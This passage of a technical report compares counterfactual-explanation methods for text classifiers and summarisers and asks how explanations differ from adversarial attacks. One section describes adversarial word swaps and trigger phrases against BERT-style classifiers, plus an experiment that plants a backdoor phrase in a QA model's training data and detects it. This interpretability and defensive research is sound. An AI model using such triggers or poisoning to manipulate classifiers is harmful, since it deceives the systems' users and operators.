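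CREST, by Treviso, Ross and colleagues (2023), keeps MiCE's gap-filling editor but uses a separate model to choose the gaps, which avoids MiCE's slow search. This model learns to select a limited share of the words and predict the label from them, and the editor then rewrites those words.

### Five methods on the same classifier

These studies used different classifiers and measures, so their numbers are hard to compare. McAleese and Keane ran five methods on BERT classifiers, using 1,000 examples each from SST-2 and QNLI. SST-2 contains short sentences from film reviews. QNLI pairs a question with a sentence, and the classifier decides whether the sentence contains the answer. HotFlip and CLOSS could change up to 30% of the tokens. McAleese and Keane used the simpler version of CLOSS and ran FIZLE with GPT-4 Turbo. Similarity is 1 minus the edit distance, so a higher score means a smaller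 edit.

| Method | SST-2: flip rate | SST-2: similarity | SST-2: perplexity | QNLI: flip rate | QNLI: similarity | QNLI: perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotFlip | 63% | 0.86 | 653 | 88% | 0.92 | 132 |
| CLOSS | 96% | 0.75 | 489 | 99% | 0.95 | 102 |
| Polyjuice | 35% | 0.53 | 139 | 39% | 0.69 | 80 |
| FIZLE-naive | 88% | 0.70 | 277 | 42% | 0.77 | 69 |
| FIZLE-guided | 85% | 0.72 | 312 | 26% | 0.85 | 80 |

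McAleese and Keane see a trade-off between validity and naturalness. The methods with access to the classifier's gradients change its output more reliably, at least on QNLI, while the language models write more natural text.

But the language models' lower validity may be due to a lack of feedback rather than to the naturalness of their edits. HotFlip and CLOSS can run the classifier many times and stop when the output changes, whereas FIZLE has no way to check whether its edit worked. CLOSS also beat HotFlip on flip rate and perplexity, so restricting the candidates to plausible words did not make it less reliable. On QNLI, FIZLE was probably at a further disadvantage because the classifier and GPT-4 used different criteria for what counts as an answer. Pope and Fern found that a QNLI classifier relied heavily on words shared by the question and the sentence, so a language model that edits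 the meaning but keeps the shared words could easily fail to change that classifier's output.

The trade-off between validity and sparsity is clearer. In Bhattacharjee and colleagues' tests with the naive prompt, GPT-4o-mini's edits changed the output for every film review, but they largely rewrote the reviews, with an average edit distance of 0.64. Treviso and colleagues found that letting CREST rewrite 50% of a review instead of 30% raised validity from 75.8% to 93.2% but doubled the edit distance from 0.33 to 0.66. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) reports a similar trade-off when language models edit inputs to explain their own outputs.

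Human-written edits in the CREST study did better on both counts, with 93.4% validity and an edit distance of only 0.14. However, the study counted an edit as valid when an outside classifier gave it the intended label, which favours edits that reverse a review's meaning.

### Perplexity as a measure of naturalness

Low perplexity means that a text is predictable, but a predictable text can still be a bad edit. Polyjuice had the lowest perplexity on SST-2, which McAleese and Keane attribute to its heavy rewriting. An editor that returned every text unchanged would also score well on perplexity, but it would explain nothing.

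Perplexity doesn't even reliably match what people find natural. In the CREST study, CREST's film-review edits had a GPT-2 perplexity of 50.7, compared with 72.9 for the human-written ones, but human judges rated the human-written edits more natural. *Natural Language Counterfactual Explanations in Financial Text Classification* (Dobiczek, 2024) compared three methods on sentences from the US Federal Reserve's communications. Native English speakers rated 300 edits for fluency from 1 to 5, and their ratings had almost no correlation with perplexity (−0.06). The method with the lowest perplexity, 37, received the worst fluency rating, 2.86, while the one with the highest perplexity, 101, received the best, 3.43.

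Fluency isn't enough in a specialised field either. Nine central bank employees gave all three methods low marks for plausibility, from 1.83 to 2.45 out of 5. The most fluent method lost marks because it misused technical terms. Readable edits can still be an improvement on HotFlip's. In *Generating Plausible Counterfactual Explanations for Deep Transformers in Financial Text Classification* (2020), finance experts rated HotFlip's edits less plausible and less reasonable than a rival method's.

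These ratings don't measure how much an edit reveals about the classifier. In the toy model, "a Tuesday cast" would probably have worse perplexity than "an awful cast", but only the "Tuesday" swap exposes the fault. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) also warns that automatic measures may not capture whether people can understand or use an explanation.

### Letting the language model try again

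If FIZLE is weak because it gets only one attempt, the obvious remedy is to allow more, as *iFlip* (Wang, Wang and Feldhus, 2026) does. A language model writes an edit and the classifier labels it. If the label isn't the intended one, the language model receives feedback and revises the edit. The process stops at the first success or after a fixed number of attempts. The feedback can be the classifier's confidence, a list of the words that most influenced its label, or the language model's own written criticism of its edit.

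The table compares FIZLE with the version of iFlip that uses written criticism. Both used Llama 3.3 70B to explain a BERT classifier. Similarity measures how close the two texts are in meaning, estimated from their embeddings, with a maximum of 1.

| Task | FIZLE: flip rate | FIZLE: similarity | iFlip: flip rate | iFlip: similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 92.4% | 0.868 | 99.6% | 0.895 |
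| News topics | 41.6% | 0.707 | 90.0% | 0.527 |
| SNLI, editing the second sentence | 53.4% | 0.929 | 68.0% | 0.861 |

More attempts make language models more reliable, which supports the suspicion that McAleese and Keane's comparison partly measured access to the classifier. But the trade-off with sparsity remains. On news stories, the flip rate more than doubled, but the edits moved much further from the originals. On SNLI, nearly a third of the attempts still failed.

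Three people also rated edits of ten news stories on a six-point scale. iFlip averaged 5.13 and FIZLE 2.93 for how well their edits showed what would lead to a different outcome. The raters agreed closely, but ten stories are too few to support a firm conclusion, and many of FIZLE's edits had not changed the output.

### Does the edit explain the classifier or the editor?

The main objection to readable counterfactuals is that an editor limited to natural text can miss a classifier's reliance on unnatural cues. The edits may then reflect what the editor has learned about language more than what the classifier uses.

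Suppose a developer repairs the toy model by setting the weight of "Tuesday" to 0. Replacing one "great" with "awful" in the toy review makes the output negative both before and after the repair. This explanation is valid, small and natural, but it is the same for the faulty model and the repaired one.

Madsen and colleagues raise a version of this objection to Polyjuice. They question whether it explains the classifier, since the classifier only filters edits that another model has written. The iFlip experiments suggest that the concern applies more widely. With a smaller editor, OLMo2-7B, Wang and colleagues varied the feedback on news stories:

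| Feedback to the editor | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| None, only another attempt | 74.2% |
| Randomly chosen words | 79.4% |
| The words that mattered least to BERT, according to SHAP | 77.0% |
| The words that mattered most to BERT, according to SHAP | 80.2% |

Giving the language model the most important words worked barely better than giving it random ones. Wang and colleagues suggest that language models often rephrase whole sentences instead of changing only the listed words. If so, the edits are mostly guesses based on the model's general knowledge of news, and the classifier does little more than determine when the editing stops. Rephrasing a whole sentence also makes it hard to tell which change mattered.

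Supporters can reply that the source of an edit doesn't matter, because the edit is tested by running the classifier on the changed text. If the output differs, that is a fact about the classifier, even if the editor found the change by luck. It shows only that the whole edit was enough to change the output, but nobody has to trust the editor to accept it.

Natural edits have also exposed shortcuts. MiCE changed the rating at the end of one enthusiastic film review from 7/10 to 4/10, and the output became negative although the text was still full of praise. Ross and colleagues examined 902 edits that changed at most 5% of a review. When the aim was a negative output, MiCE removed "10/10", "8/10" and "7/10" far more often than their frequency in the reviews would predict. The editor was trained on the same kind of reviews and might have changed ratings for any classifier, but such small edits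 would rarely have changed the output of a classifier that ignored ratings.

In another test, Ross and colleagues planted a fault by putting the phrase "It is interesting to note that" in front of the sentence containing the correct answer in 10% of a question-answering model's training examples. The model was 84% accurate, the same as a model trained on the original data, so its accuracy did not reveal the fault. But 17.2% of MiCE's edits contained "interesting to note that". Deleting words or colouring a heatmap could not have found the fault on a passage that didn't contain the phrase.

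This is good evidence that natural edits can uncover hidden cues, but the planted phrase is ordinary English, so the test gives little evidence about unnatural cues. Also, if the editor was trained on the altered passages too, it could have learned the phrase from them rather than from the model it was explaining.

Methods that produce only natural text cannot find some cues. These methods are unlikely to produce "zoning tapping fiennes", the phrase that caused a classifier to label positive film reviews as negative. This limitation matters little to someone who wants to understand the classification of an ordinary review, but a great deal to someone protecting the classifier against attack.

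The fault in the toy model is different, because natural text can reveal it. "A great cast, a dull plot, but great fun on a Tuesday" is a natural sentence, yet the three added words lower the probability of "positive" from 0.924 to 0.378, making the output negative. An editor trying to make a review sound negative probably wouldn't think of adding them. HotFlip finds "Tuesday" immediately but puts it in a sentence that nobody would write. McAleese and Keane recommend combining gradient-based methods with language models. That would work well here, because the gradient would identify the suspicious word and the language model would write a natural sentence to test it.

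## What separates an explanation from an adversarial attack

Replacing "great" with "Tuesday" shows a developer a fault in the toy model, but it also shows a dishonest user how to make a good review count as bad. Madsen and colleagues list adversarial examples and counterfactuals as separate kinds of explanation. Adversarial examples show what would break the model's prediction, while counterfactuals show what counts as a valid opposite example for the model. In practice the two are hard to tell apart, because the same search can produce either.

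### Two questions about an edit

An edit can change the model's output, a competent reader's answer, both or neither. The table shows an example of each, applied to the toy review "A great cast, a dull plot, but great fun", which the model and most readers would classify as positive.

| Edited review | Model's output (probability of "positive") | Reader's answer | Kind of edit |
|---|---|---|---|
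| A Tuesday cast, a dull plot, but great fun | negative (0.119) | positive | adversarial: the model is oversensitive |
| Not a great cast, a dull plot, and not great fun | positive (0.924) | negative | the model is undersensitive |
| An awful cast, a dull plot, and no fun | negative (0.047) | negative | ordinary counterfactual |
| A great cast, a thin plot, but great fun | positive (0.971) | positive | harmless paraphrase |

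A model is oversensitive if an edit to the input changes its output but not a reader's answer. It is undersensitive if its output stays the same when an edit changes the reader's answer or leaves nothing to answer, as when input reduction cut the question about Tesla to "did". The toy model has both faults, since it reacts to the day of the week and ignores "not".

Some edits are hard to classify as counterfactual or adversarial because readers disagree about the correct label. Replacing only the first "great" with "awful" gives "An awful cast, a dull plot, but great fun", which the model labels negative. The edit is an ordinary counterfactual for readers who agree, but adversarial for those who would still call the review positive because it ends with "great fun".

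The table also depends on the model's original output being correct. The toy model labels "A great cast on a Tuesday" negative, with a probability of 0.119 for "positive", although any reader would call it positive. Deleting "on a Tuesday" changes the model's output but not the reader's answer, just as an attack would. But the deletion corrects a mistake, and it is probably the best available explanation of it.

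### Why input reduction counts as an attack

Wallace and colleagues classify input reduction as an attack because it usually leaves nonsense. But they describe attacks as methods that change the model's output in a desired way, and input reduction keeps the output the same. HotFlip looks for oversensitivity and input reduction tends to expose undersensitivity, so both can reveal a mismatch between the model and a reader.

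The reader and the model still agree after some reductions. If "boring and disappointing" shrinks to "boring", for example, the remaining word is a sensible explanation. People in Feng and colleagues' tests also answered some of the reduced questions correctly. "Attack" therefore describes the usual result of input reduction better than it describes the procedure.

Under a stricter definition, even the fragment "did" would not count as an adversarial example. *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (Freiesleben, 2020) requires an adversarial input to change the model's output, and the new output to be wrong. DrQA's answer did not change, and it could not be wrong because "did" has no correct answer.

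### One search with two names

*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed using counterfactuals to explain automated decisions to the people they affect. A bank might tell a rejected applicant who earns £30,000 that it would have approved the loan if they had earned £45,000. A program finds such statements by searching for the smallest change to the input that produces the desired output. Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that researchers already used this search to attack image classifiers, and call the result of an attack "a counterfactual by a different name".

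Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, worked out when the two searches give the same answer. Suppose that near the input $x$ the model's score is roughly linear, $f(x) = w \cdot x + b$, and that the decision changes where the score is 0. If Wachter and colleagues' method must reach a target score $s$ exactly, it changes the input by

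$$\delta = \frac{s - f(x)}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w$$

DeepFool, a well-known attack on image classifiers, changes it by

$$\delta = -\frac{f(x)}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w$$

When the target is the decision boundary, $s = 0$ and the two formulas are identical.

Pawelczyk and colleagues then compared two counterfactual methods with three attacks. Some of the five methods follow the gradient, and others search with a generative model, which has learned to produce realistic data. The neural networks they tested predicted people's incomes or decided whether to release defendants on bail. For each input, they ranked the features by how much each method changed them, then calculated the correlation between the rankings. A correlation of 1 means that the rankings are in the same order.

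| | Attacks that use the gradient | Attack that uses a generative model |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactuals from the gradient | 0.92–0.97 | 0.71–0.74 |
| Counterfactuals from a generative model | 0.63–0.70 | 0.98–1.00 |

The type of search a method used mattered much more than whether its inventors meant it to explain or to attack. A gradient-based counterfactual method had more in common with a gradient-based attack than with the attack usually paired with the other counterfactual method. The experiment somewhat exaggerates the similarity because the researchers let the counterfactual methods change every feature, while a method meant to advise applicants would normally leave features such as age and race alone. The data were also tables of numbers, not text.

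### Size, visibility and realism

Wachter and colleagues thought that the measure of distance separated explanations from attacks. The usual attacks make small changes to many variables, while a person can take in only a few changes. They suggest the measure

$$d(x, x') = \sum_k \frac{|x_k - x'_k|}{\text{MAD}_k}$$

where $\text{MAD}_k$, the median absolute deviation, shows how much feature $k$ typically varies in the data. Minimising this distance tends to leave most features unchanged. In reply, Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, point to an experiment in which changing a single pixel was usually enough to make an image classifier give a wrong label. An edit that small is easy to describe but explains very little. Size does not help with text either, since "Tuesday" and "awful" both replace one word.

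Visibility seems a more promising criterion. McAleese and Keane contrast the imperceptible changes of attacks with the noticeable changes of counterfactuals. This contrast comes from images, where an attack can alter every pixel slightly without anyone seeing a difference. In text, readers can easily see a replaced word or a misspelling such as "mooP". In Freiesleben's example of a visible attack, a loan applicant claims two more pets than she has. The bank can read the number on the form but is unlikely to check it. He concludes that hiding or highlighting a change is a matter of presentation.

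Wachter and colleagues also suggest that counterfactuals differ from adversarial attacks in realism, because a counterfactual should describe a possible world, whereas adversarial images seem to lie slightly outside the space of real images. Browne and Swift object that manipulated images are part of the real world, and that some adversarial images still fool classifiers when printed and photographed. Freiesleben adds that the most dangerous attacks use realistic inputs unlike any the model has seen. One of the attacks in Pawelczyk and colleagues' comparison uses a generative model to keep its results natural.

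Attacks on text can be realistic, such as HotFlip's sentence calling "enigma" a "terrific" name for a movie, or the toy review with "on a Tuesday" added at the end. Both would pass a filter for natural language.

### What the maker intends

Some researchers define an adversarial example as a counterfactual made to deceive, but Freiesleben argues that a definition should not depend on who uses the edit or why. An applicant might want a counterfactual to cheat, and an attacker might want a realistic edit because people are less likely to notice it. If a developer and a spammer both replace "great" with "Tuesday" in the same sentence, they get the same text and the same output.

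If the bank in the pets example told the applicant that two more pets would have secured the loan, it would be giving her both a true explanation and a way to cheat. An auditor could also learn from the explanation that the bank's model relies on something irrelevant.

People's intentions still affect which edits they find. HotFlip's word-swap rules favour edits that keep the meaning of the text, while someone who wants a readable counterfactual will usually ask for an edit that reverses it. These restrictions make one kind of result more likely, but we can only tell which kind we have from the edited text and the model's output.

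### Whether people understand what changed

Browne and Swift argue that an explanation must change something meaningful to people. Income and exam grades are meaningful on their own, but knowing how red one pixel is doesn't help anyone understand why a network labelled a photograph "building". A meaningful feature need not be a fair basis for a decision. If changing an applicant's race changes a hiring decision, the counterfactual explains the decision and also gives a good reason to reject it.

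This may account for much of the difference between counterfactuals for loan decisions and attacks on images. Browne and Swift suggest searching for changes to a network's internal features instead of the image's pixels, if researchers can learn what those features mean. An explanation might then be that the network would have output "car" if a unit that responds to hubcaps had been more active.

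Their answer works less well for words. They count individual letters as raw data with little meaning, which fits "mooP", but "good" and "terrific" are both meaningful words, and swapping one for the other still fooled a classifier. Freiesleben notes that attackers of loan models also change meaningful features that experts consider irrelevant to the decision. Whether a person can learn something from an edit therefore depends on its meaning, but a meaningful edit can still be an attack.

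### Whether the new output is wrong

Freiesleben's main proposal is that an adversarial input must receive a wrong output, whereas a counterfactual's output may be right or wrong. He supports this by imagining a classifier that never makes a mistake. We could still find counterfactuals for it by turning a handwritten 3 into a similar-looking 9 and seeing what changes its answer, but there would be no adversarial examples because nobody could fool it.

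He also proposes a smaller difference. In his definitions, a counterfactual must be the closest input to $x$ that gets a different output, while an adversarial input $a$ only has to be within some chosen distance $\epsilon$:

$$d(a, x) < \epsilon, \quad f(a) \neq f(x), \quad f(a) \neq \text{the correct label of } a$$

Unnecessary changes make an explanation misleading, though an attacker can tolerate them. If an edit replaces "great" with "awful" and "cast" with "crew", and the output changes, a reader might conclude that "crew" contributed even though it has no weight. If a counterfactual must change no more words than necessary, many of MiCE's edits would not strictly qualify. Freiesleben accepts that such edits can still be useful explanations.

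The definitions overlap. The "Tuesday" swap is a counterfactual because it changes only one word, and also adversarial because the model's output is wrong.

This proposal best fits the two questions in the table, and it handles the case where the model starts with a mistake. Deleting "on a Tuesday" from "A great cast on a Tuesday" produces a correct output, so it isn't an attack. But a search program has access to the model's output and not the correct answer, so a person has to read the edited text to apply the test.

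Freiesleben uses the same idea to explain why the same search mostly produces adversarial attacks on image data but useful counterfactuals on loan data. Training data cover a tiny part of all possible images. Real images from different classes are usually far apart, so the nearest image that the model labels differently is likely to be one it hasn't learned to classify reliably. Loan data have fewer features with simpler relationships, and researchers often add constraints to keep the counterfactuals realistic.

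Text has a similar problem to images. A 20-word review and a 10,000-word vocabulary allow about 200,000 single-word swaps, most of which make no sense. If the search allows all of them, it can easily find one that changes the output for a bad reason. This is an argument for limiting the candidates, as CLOSS does, although the limit may also exclude a word like "Tuesday".

Some decisions have no correct answer to compare with the output. Browne and Swift point out that when a bank uses a model to decide who gets a loan, the output determines the outcome instead of predicting it. We can still ask whether the decision was fair or followed the bank's rules, but people may disagree about the answer. The same difficulty arises when a website uses a classifier to decide which posts to remove.

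### When an ugly edit is a true explanation

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue that many attacks work because the model has learned patterns that do predict the correct label, but that people don't see or don't consider relevant. So far, this report has treated a wrong output as evidence of a defect in the model, but on their account it may not be.

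For a task with two labels, $y = 1$ and $y = -1$, they call a feature $f$ useful if it tends to agree with the label:

$$\mathbb{E}[y \cdot f(x)] \geq \rho \quad \text{for some } \rho > 0$$

It is non-robust if an attacker can reverse this agreement with a small permitted change $\delta$, so that

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta}\, y \cdot f(x + \delta)\Big] < 0$$

Suppose critics really wrote harsher reviews of films they saw on Tuesdays. The word "Tuesday" would then be useful, because it would help a model predict the verdict on new reviews, and non-robust, because anyone could add it without changing what the review says. In the toy model, the word's weight is only an accident of the training data, so the word would not be useful on new reviews.

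Ilyas and colleagues tested their idea on CIFAR-10. They altered each training photograph very slightly so that a network gave it a chosen wrong label, then recorded that label as the correct one. A photograph that still looked like a dog might be labelled "cat". They trained a new network on these apparently mislabelled photographs and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled ones.

| Training pictures | Accuracy on ordinary photographs |
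|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% |
| Altered pictures, wrong labels chosen at random | 63.3% |
| Altered pictures, each class always given the same wrong label | 43.7% |

Guessing would give about 10%. The last result is especially convincing because the visible content consistently pointed to the wrong label during training, so a network that learned only from what people can see would have done badly on ordinary photographs. The tiny alterations must have contained patterns that also occur in real pictures of the new class.

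Ilyas and colleagues, like Carter and colleagues in their work on overinterpretation, warn that sensible-looking explanations can hide what a model uses. They conclude that explanations that are both faithful and meaningful require training models differently. This supports using edits that look senseless to people as evidence, but an edit that only adds a pattern, such as the "Tuesday" swap, is still a weak explanation of the original output.

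#### Bugs as well as features

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, replied that some adversarial examples result from quirks of one classifier, not from patterns in the data. He designed alterations that fooled one network but not others trained the same way. A new network trained on the altered pictures did not learn to classify ordinary photographs. Ilyas and colleagues accept that such examples exist, but say their argument requires only that useful non-robust features cause some adversarial examples.

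Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, question how useful non-robust features are. They trained networks on pictures containing only robust or only non-robust features, using four training methods, three of which don't need labels. With contrastive learning, one of the label-free methods, robust features gave 79.1% of the accuracy that ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures gave, and non-robust features gave 43.3%. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to a particular way of training, which is a good reason not to treat them as general knowledge about the pictures. A faithful explanation of a classifier that uses such a shortcut should still include it.

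Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, argue that some non-robust features respond to small patterns that look meaningless alone but are closely connected to patterns people recognise. Other non-robust features respond to artefacts of the dataset.

Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, found that adversarial attacks exploit both bugs and features. To tell them apart, they trained four more copies of the attacked network from different random starting points. An alteration that also greatly changes the copies' outputs probably uses a feature, meaning a pattern in the data, while one that hardly changes them probably exploits a bug in the attacked network.

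A score of 1 for this reaction means that the copies responded as differently to the original and altered pictures as they would to two real pictures from the two classes. When attacks could change each colour value by at most 3 out of 255, 39.6% of successful attacks scored below 0.1. With a limit of 8, only 0.2% did. The weakest attacks therefore relied on bugs much more often, which is another reason not to assume that the smallest edit gives the best explanation.

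Crawford and colleagues also repeated Nakkiran's experiment. Networks trained on attacked pictures with randomly chosen wrong labels reached 62.0% accuracy when the attacks were ordinary, but only 11.3% when the attacks were designed not to affect the copies. The designed attacks were also fragile, since only 3.9% of them still received the false label after small random crops, rotations and colour changes, compared with 95.1% of ordinary attacks.

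All these experiments used images, but someone who finds a strange word swap could run similar checks by trying the word in other sentences and on copies of the classifier trained from different starting points. The "Tuesday" swap would pass both checks, because the word has the same weight in every sentence and every copy would learn from the same few harsh reviews. Only new reviews that mention Tuesday could show that the pattern was an accident.

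## Summarisation models: which parts of the source produced the summary

Explaining a summary by editing the article requires first choosing a test for whether two summaries count as the same. A classifier outputs a label, so it is easy to tell whether an edit changed the output. Two summaries of an article, however, can share few words and mean the same thing, or differ only by a "not" and mean opposite things.

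A summariser also writes one token at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. For an article $x$, the probability of a summary with tokens $y_1, \ldots, y_T$ is

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1})$$

A summarisation model may write "Barack" because of the article, but once it has, the next word will almost certainly be "Obama", whatever the article says.

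### Does the next word need the article?

Xu and Durrett (2021), in *Dissecting Generation Modes for Abstractive Summarization Models via Ablation and Attribution*, examined one word choice at a time. They used BART, a language model from 2019, in versions trained to summarise two collections of news articles. XSum summaries are single sentences, while CNN/DM summaries consist of bullet points. The researchers compared four configurations, all of which receive the summary written so far:

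| Configuration | Model | Article |
|---|---|---|
| $\text{LM}_\emptyset$ | BART before summarisation training | none |
| $\text{S}_\emptyset$ | BART summariser | none |
| $\text{S}_{\text{part}}$ | BART summariser | part |
| $\text{S}_{\text{full}}$ | BART summariser | all |

They assume that a partial input is sufficient, though perhaps not necessary, if it nearly reproduces the full model's probabilities for the next word. To compare two sets of probabilities $P$ and $Q$, they add up the differences over the whole vocabulary, which gives the L1 distance:

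$$D(P, Q) = \sum_i |p_i - q_i|$$

The distance is 0 when the two models' probabilities are identical and 2 when they give probability to entirely different tokens. In one example, the summary begins with "David", and the full model gives "Cameron" a probability of 0.99. Without the article, $\text{LM}_\emptyset$ gives it 0.01, so the distance is at least 1.96. Later in the summary, after "Sadiq", both models give "Khan" a probability of 0.99, so the distance is at most 0.02.

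Xu and Durrett mapped every summary token by how far each of the two article-free configurations was from the full model. The table shows the main regions of the XSum map.

| What the choice seems to rest on | Distance from $\text{LM}_\emptyset$ | Distance from $\text{S}_\emptyset$ | Share of choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| The article | 0.5–2 | 0.5–2 | 69.6% |
| General language knowledge | 0–0.5 | 0–0.5 | 17.6% |
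| Something from pretraining | 0–0.5 | 1.5–2 | 2.5% |
| Something from summarisation training | 1.5–2 | 0–0.5 | 2.1% |

The remaining 8% or so fall between these regions. About half of the choices based on general language knowledge are prepositions and words like "the". Others complete familiar names, such as "Nations" after "United".

The smallest region contains phrasing that the summariser learned from its training summaries. For example, 0.5% of those summaries open with "in our series of letters from African journalists", and the summariser can produce parts of this phrase without being given an article. This is useful for a developer to know, because such a phrase could appear in a summary of an article unrelated to the series.

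The pretraining region is harder to interpret. After "Danny Welbeck was named man of the", $\text{LM}_\emptyset$ and the full model both predicted "match", while $\text{S}_\emptyset$ predicted "year". Xu and Durrett suspected that BART had memorised some of the articles before its summarisation training. They searched OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages, and found 4.46% of the CNN/DM test examples there. But the Welbeck article contained "man of the match", and the summariser predicted "year" without the article, so the full model may have copied "match" from the text.

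An empty article is also an off-distribution input for a summariser. As a check, Xu and Durrett trained another BART model to write summaries without an article. Its most probable word matched that of $\text{S}_\emptyset$ 55% of the time, which they consider high. They also acknowledge that the full model may work differently internally even when a smaller input gives the same prediction. For example, it may have used the article to predict a word in the language-knowledge region, even though the word could be predicted without it.

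### Showing one word, masking one word

When a choice does depend on the article, the next task is to find the words responsible. Xu and Durrett ranked the article's words using leave-one-out with masking, which they call occlusion. They then tested the top-ranked word by giving the summariser only that word from the article, and by giving it the whole article with that word masked. Both inputs also included the summary so far.

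The article in their example reports that the prime minister, at a rally for the Conservative candidate Zac Goldsmith, warned against a Labour victory in London.

| Next word in the summary | Top-ranked word in the article | Probability with nothing shown → only that word shown | Probability with the full article → that word masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cameron | minister | 0.01 → 0.90 | 0.99 → 0.99 |
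| for | Labour | 0.96 → 0.94 | 0.98 → 0.91 |
| mayoral | 100 | 0.01 → 0.01 | 0.57 → 0.57 |
| Sadiq (first token) | Khan | 0.01 → 0.01 | 0.97 → 0.38 |
| Khan | Jeremy | 0.99 → 0.99 | 0.99 → 0.99 |

If the summary already contains "David", the article's word "Minister" is a minimal sufficient input for "Cameron" at any threshold between 0.01 and 0.90. The full explanation therefore includes "David", a word that the model wrote itself. "Minister" is not necessary, because other words in the article are enough without it.

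"Sadiq" shows the opposite pattern. "Khan" alone does nothing, but masking it cuts the probability of "Sadiq" from 0.97 to 0.38. "Khan" is therefore necessary if the sameness test requires a probability of at least 0.5, but it may not be if the test only requires "Sadiq" to remain the most probable choice.

The last row shows a limit of explaining one word at a time. After "Sadiq", the model can write "Khan" without the article, so the map attributes the surname to general language knowledge. But "Khan" in the article had helped to produce "Sadiq". The article therefore influenced the surname indirectly, and a test that holds the earlier words of the summary fixed cannot detect that influence.

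Neither test found any effect for "mayoral". Xu and Durrett think the model drew on many parts of the article at once, which no ranking of single words can show well.

### Words that need two sentences

Xu and Durrett also gave the summariser one sentence of the article at a time. With the best single sentence, it gave the chosen word a probability of at least 0.96 in half of the cases on XSum, and at least 0.95 in three quarters of the cases on CNN/DM. A sentence or two is therefore often enough to produce a particular word.

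When no single sentence gave a probability of 0.5, the researchers tried every pair of sentences. In 16.7% of cases on CNN/DM and 6.0% on XSum, some pair raised the probability by at least 0.5 over the best single sentence. It is unclear from the paper whether these are percentages of all word choices or only of the difficult ones.

One of these summaries says that a cyclist named Atherton won the "UCI" Mountain Bike World Cup, although the article never mentions the UCI, cycling's governing body. The model assigned "UCI" a probability of 0.09 when given only a sentence about the World Cup title, 0.16 when given only a sentence about the final race, and 0.71 when given both. This resembles the AND rule, but most of the sentence pairs that Xu and Durrett inspected concerned the choice of what to write about at the start of the summary, and fewer involved merging facts from both sentences.

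Searching for pairs is practical for short articles, because 20 sentences form only 190 pairs, but the computation grows quickly for larger combinations. In *JoPA*, Chang, Cao and colleagues (2025) also look for combinations, and they criticise earlier explanations of generated text for scoring each part of a prompt independently.

### Which ranking finds the right words?

Xu and Durrett compared several ways of ranking the article's words, using the model's word choices on XSum that depend on the article. They either showed the model the top-ranked words or sentences or removed them from the article, then measured its loss on the word it had originally chosen. A good ranking gives a low loss when the top-ranked text is shown and a high loss when it is removed. The loss was 4.61 with no article and 0.92 with the full article.

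| Ranking | 16 tokens shown | 16 tokens masked | 1 sentence shown | 1 sentence removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 3.52 | 2.89 | 2.99 | 1.04 |
| Start of the article | 3.01 | 1.21 | 2.61 | 1.27 |
| Leave-one-out | 2.23 | 2.98 | 1.97 | 1.86 |
| Attention weights | 2.33 | 3.33 | 1.93 | 1.59 |
| Gradient times input | 2.19 | 3.27 | 1.86 | 1.68 |
| Integrated gradients | 2.08 | 3.46 | 1.68 | 1.74 |

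Integrated gradients did best overall. Leave-one-out did best only when a single sentence was removed, a test close to what the method itself measures. When 16 tokens were masked, it did barely better than random choice. News articles often repeat their main facts, so this may be the OR problem again.

Even the best 16 tokens were far from sufficient. Their loss of 2.08 corresponds to a typical probability of about 0.12 for the chosen word, compared with 0.40 for the full article. Four sentences chosen with the same method reduced the loss to 1.17, or a probability of about 0.31. Sentences therefore seem better than isolated words for explaining a summary, partly because they include much more text and partly because they remain grammatical.

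### The sentences a person would pick

People can also identify which sentences of an article a summary came from. Suhara and Alikaniotis (2024), in *Source Identification in Abstractive Summarization*, hired annotators to mark the sentences that contributed to a summary and to judge whether those sentences were enough to write it. People wrote some of the summaries, and PEGASUS, a summarisation model, generated the others.

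Annotators judged that 95.0% of the PEGASUS summaries for CNN/DM could be written entirely from the marked sentences, but only 37.3% of those for XSum. Many XSum summaries contain details that are not in the article, so no marked sentence could support them. The figure was even lower for XSum summaries written by people, at 30.3%, which suggests that the model learned from its training data to add details.

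Suhara and Alikaniotis kept the summaries that could be written from the marked sentences and tested whether programs could find those sentences. Their own method is leave-one-out applied to sentences. It removes a sentence $s$ and measures how much the perplexity of the original summary $Y$ rises:

$$R(s) = \text{PPL}(Y \mid X_{\setminus s}) - \text{PPL}(Y \mid X)$$

The table shows how well three methods ranked the sentences for PEGASUS summaries, where 1 means perfect agreement with the annotators.

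| Method | XSum | CNN/DM |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in perplexity | 0.898 | 0.880 |
| Similarity in meaning to the summary (SimCSE) | 0.858 | 0.914 |
| Attention weights | 0.705 | 0.631 |

CNN/DM summaries copy heavily from the article, so looking for article sentences similar to the summary works well. On XSum, where the model rewrites more, running the model was more informative. However, agreement with annotators measures plausibility, according to Jacovi and Goldberg's rule. The similarity method doesn't run the summariser, so it would give the same ranking if another model had written the same summary.

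A further experiment comes closer to testing sufficiency. Suhara and Alikaniotis gave the summarisers only the sentences that annotators had marked, then compared the new summaries with the human-written ones using ROUGE-1, which measures word overlap. PEGASUS's score rose slightly on CNN/DM, from 47.13 to 47.55. On XSum, it fell from 53.40 to 48.36, and some of the new summaries contained invented details. The unmarked sentences had apparently given the model useful context. Sentences that are enough for a person to write an XSum summary are therefore often not enough for the model, although a test of sufficiency should compare the new summary with the model's own original.

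### Turning a summary into a number

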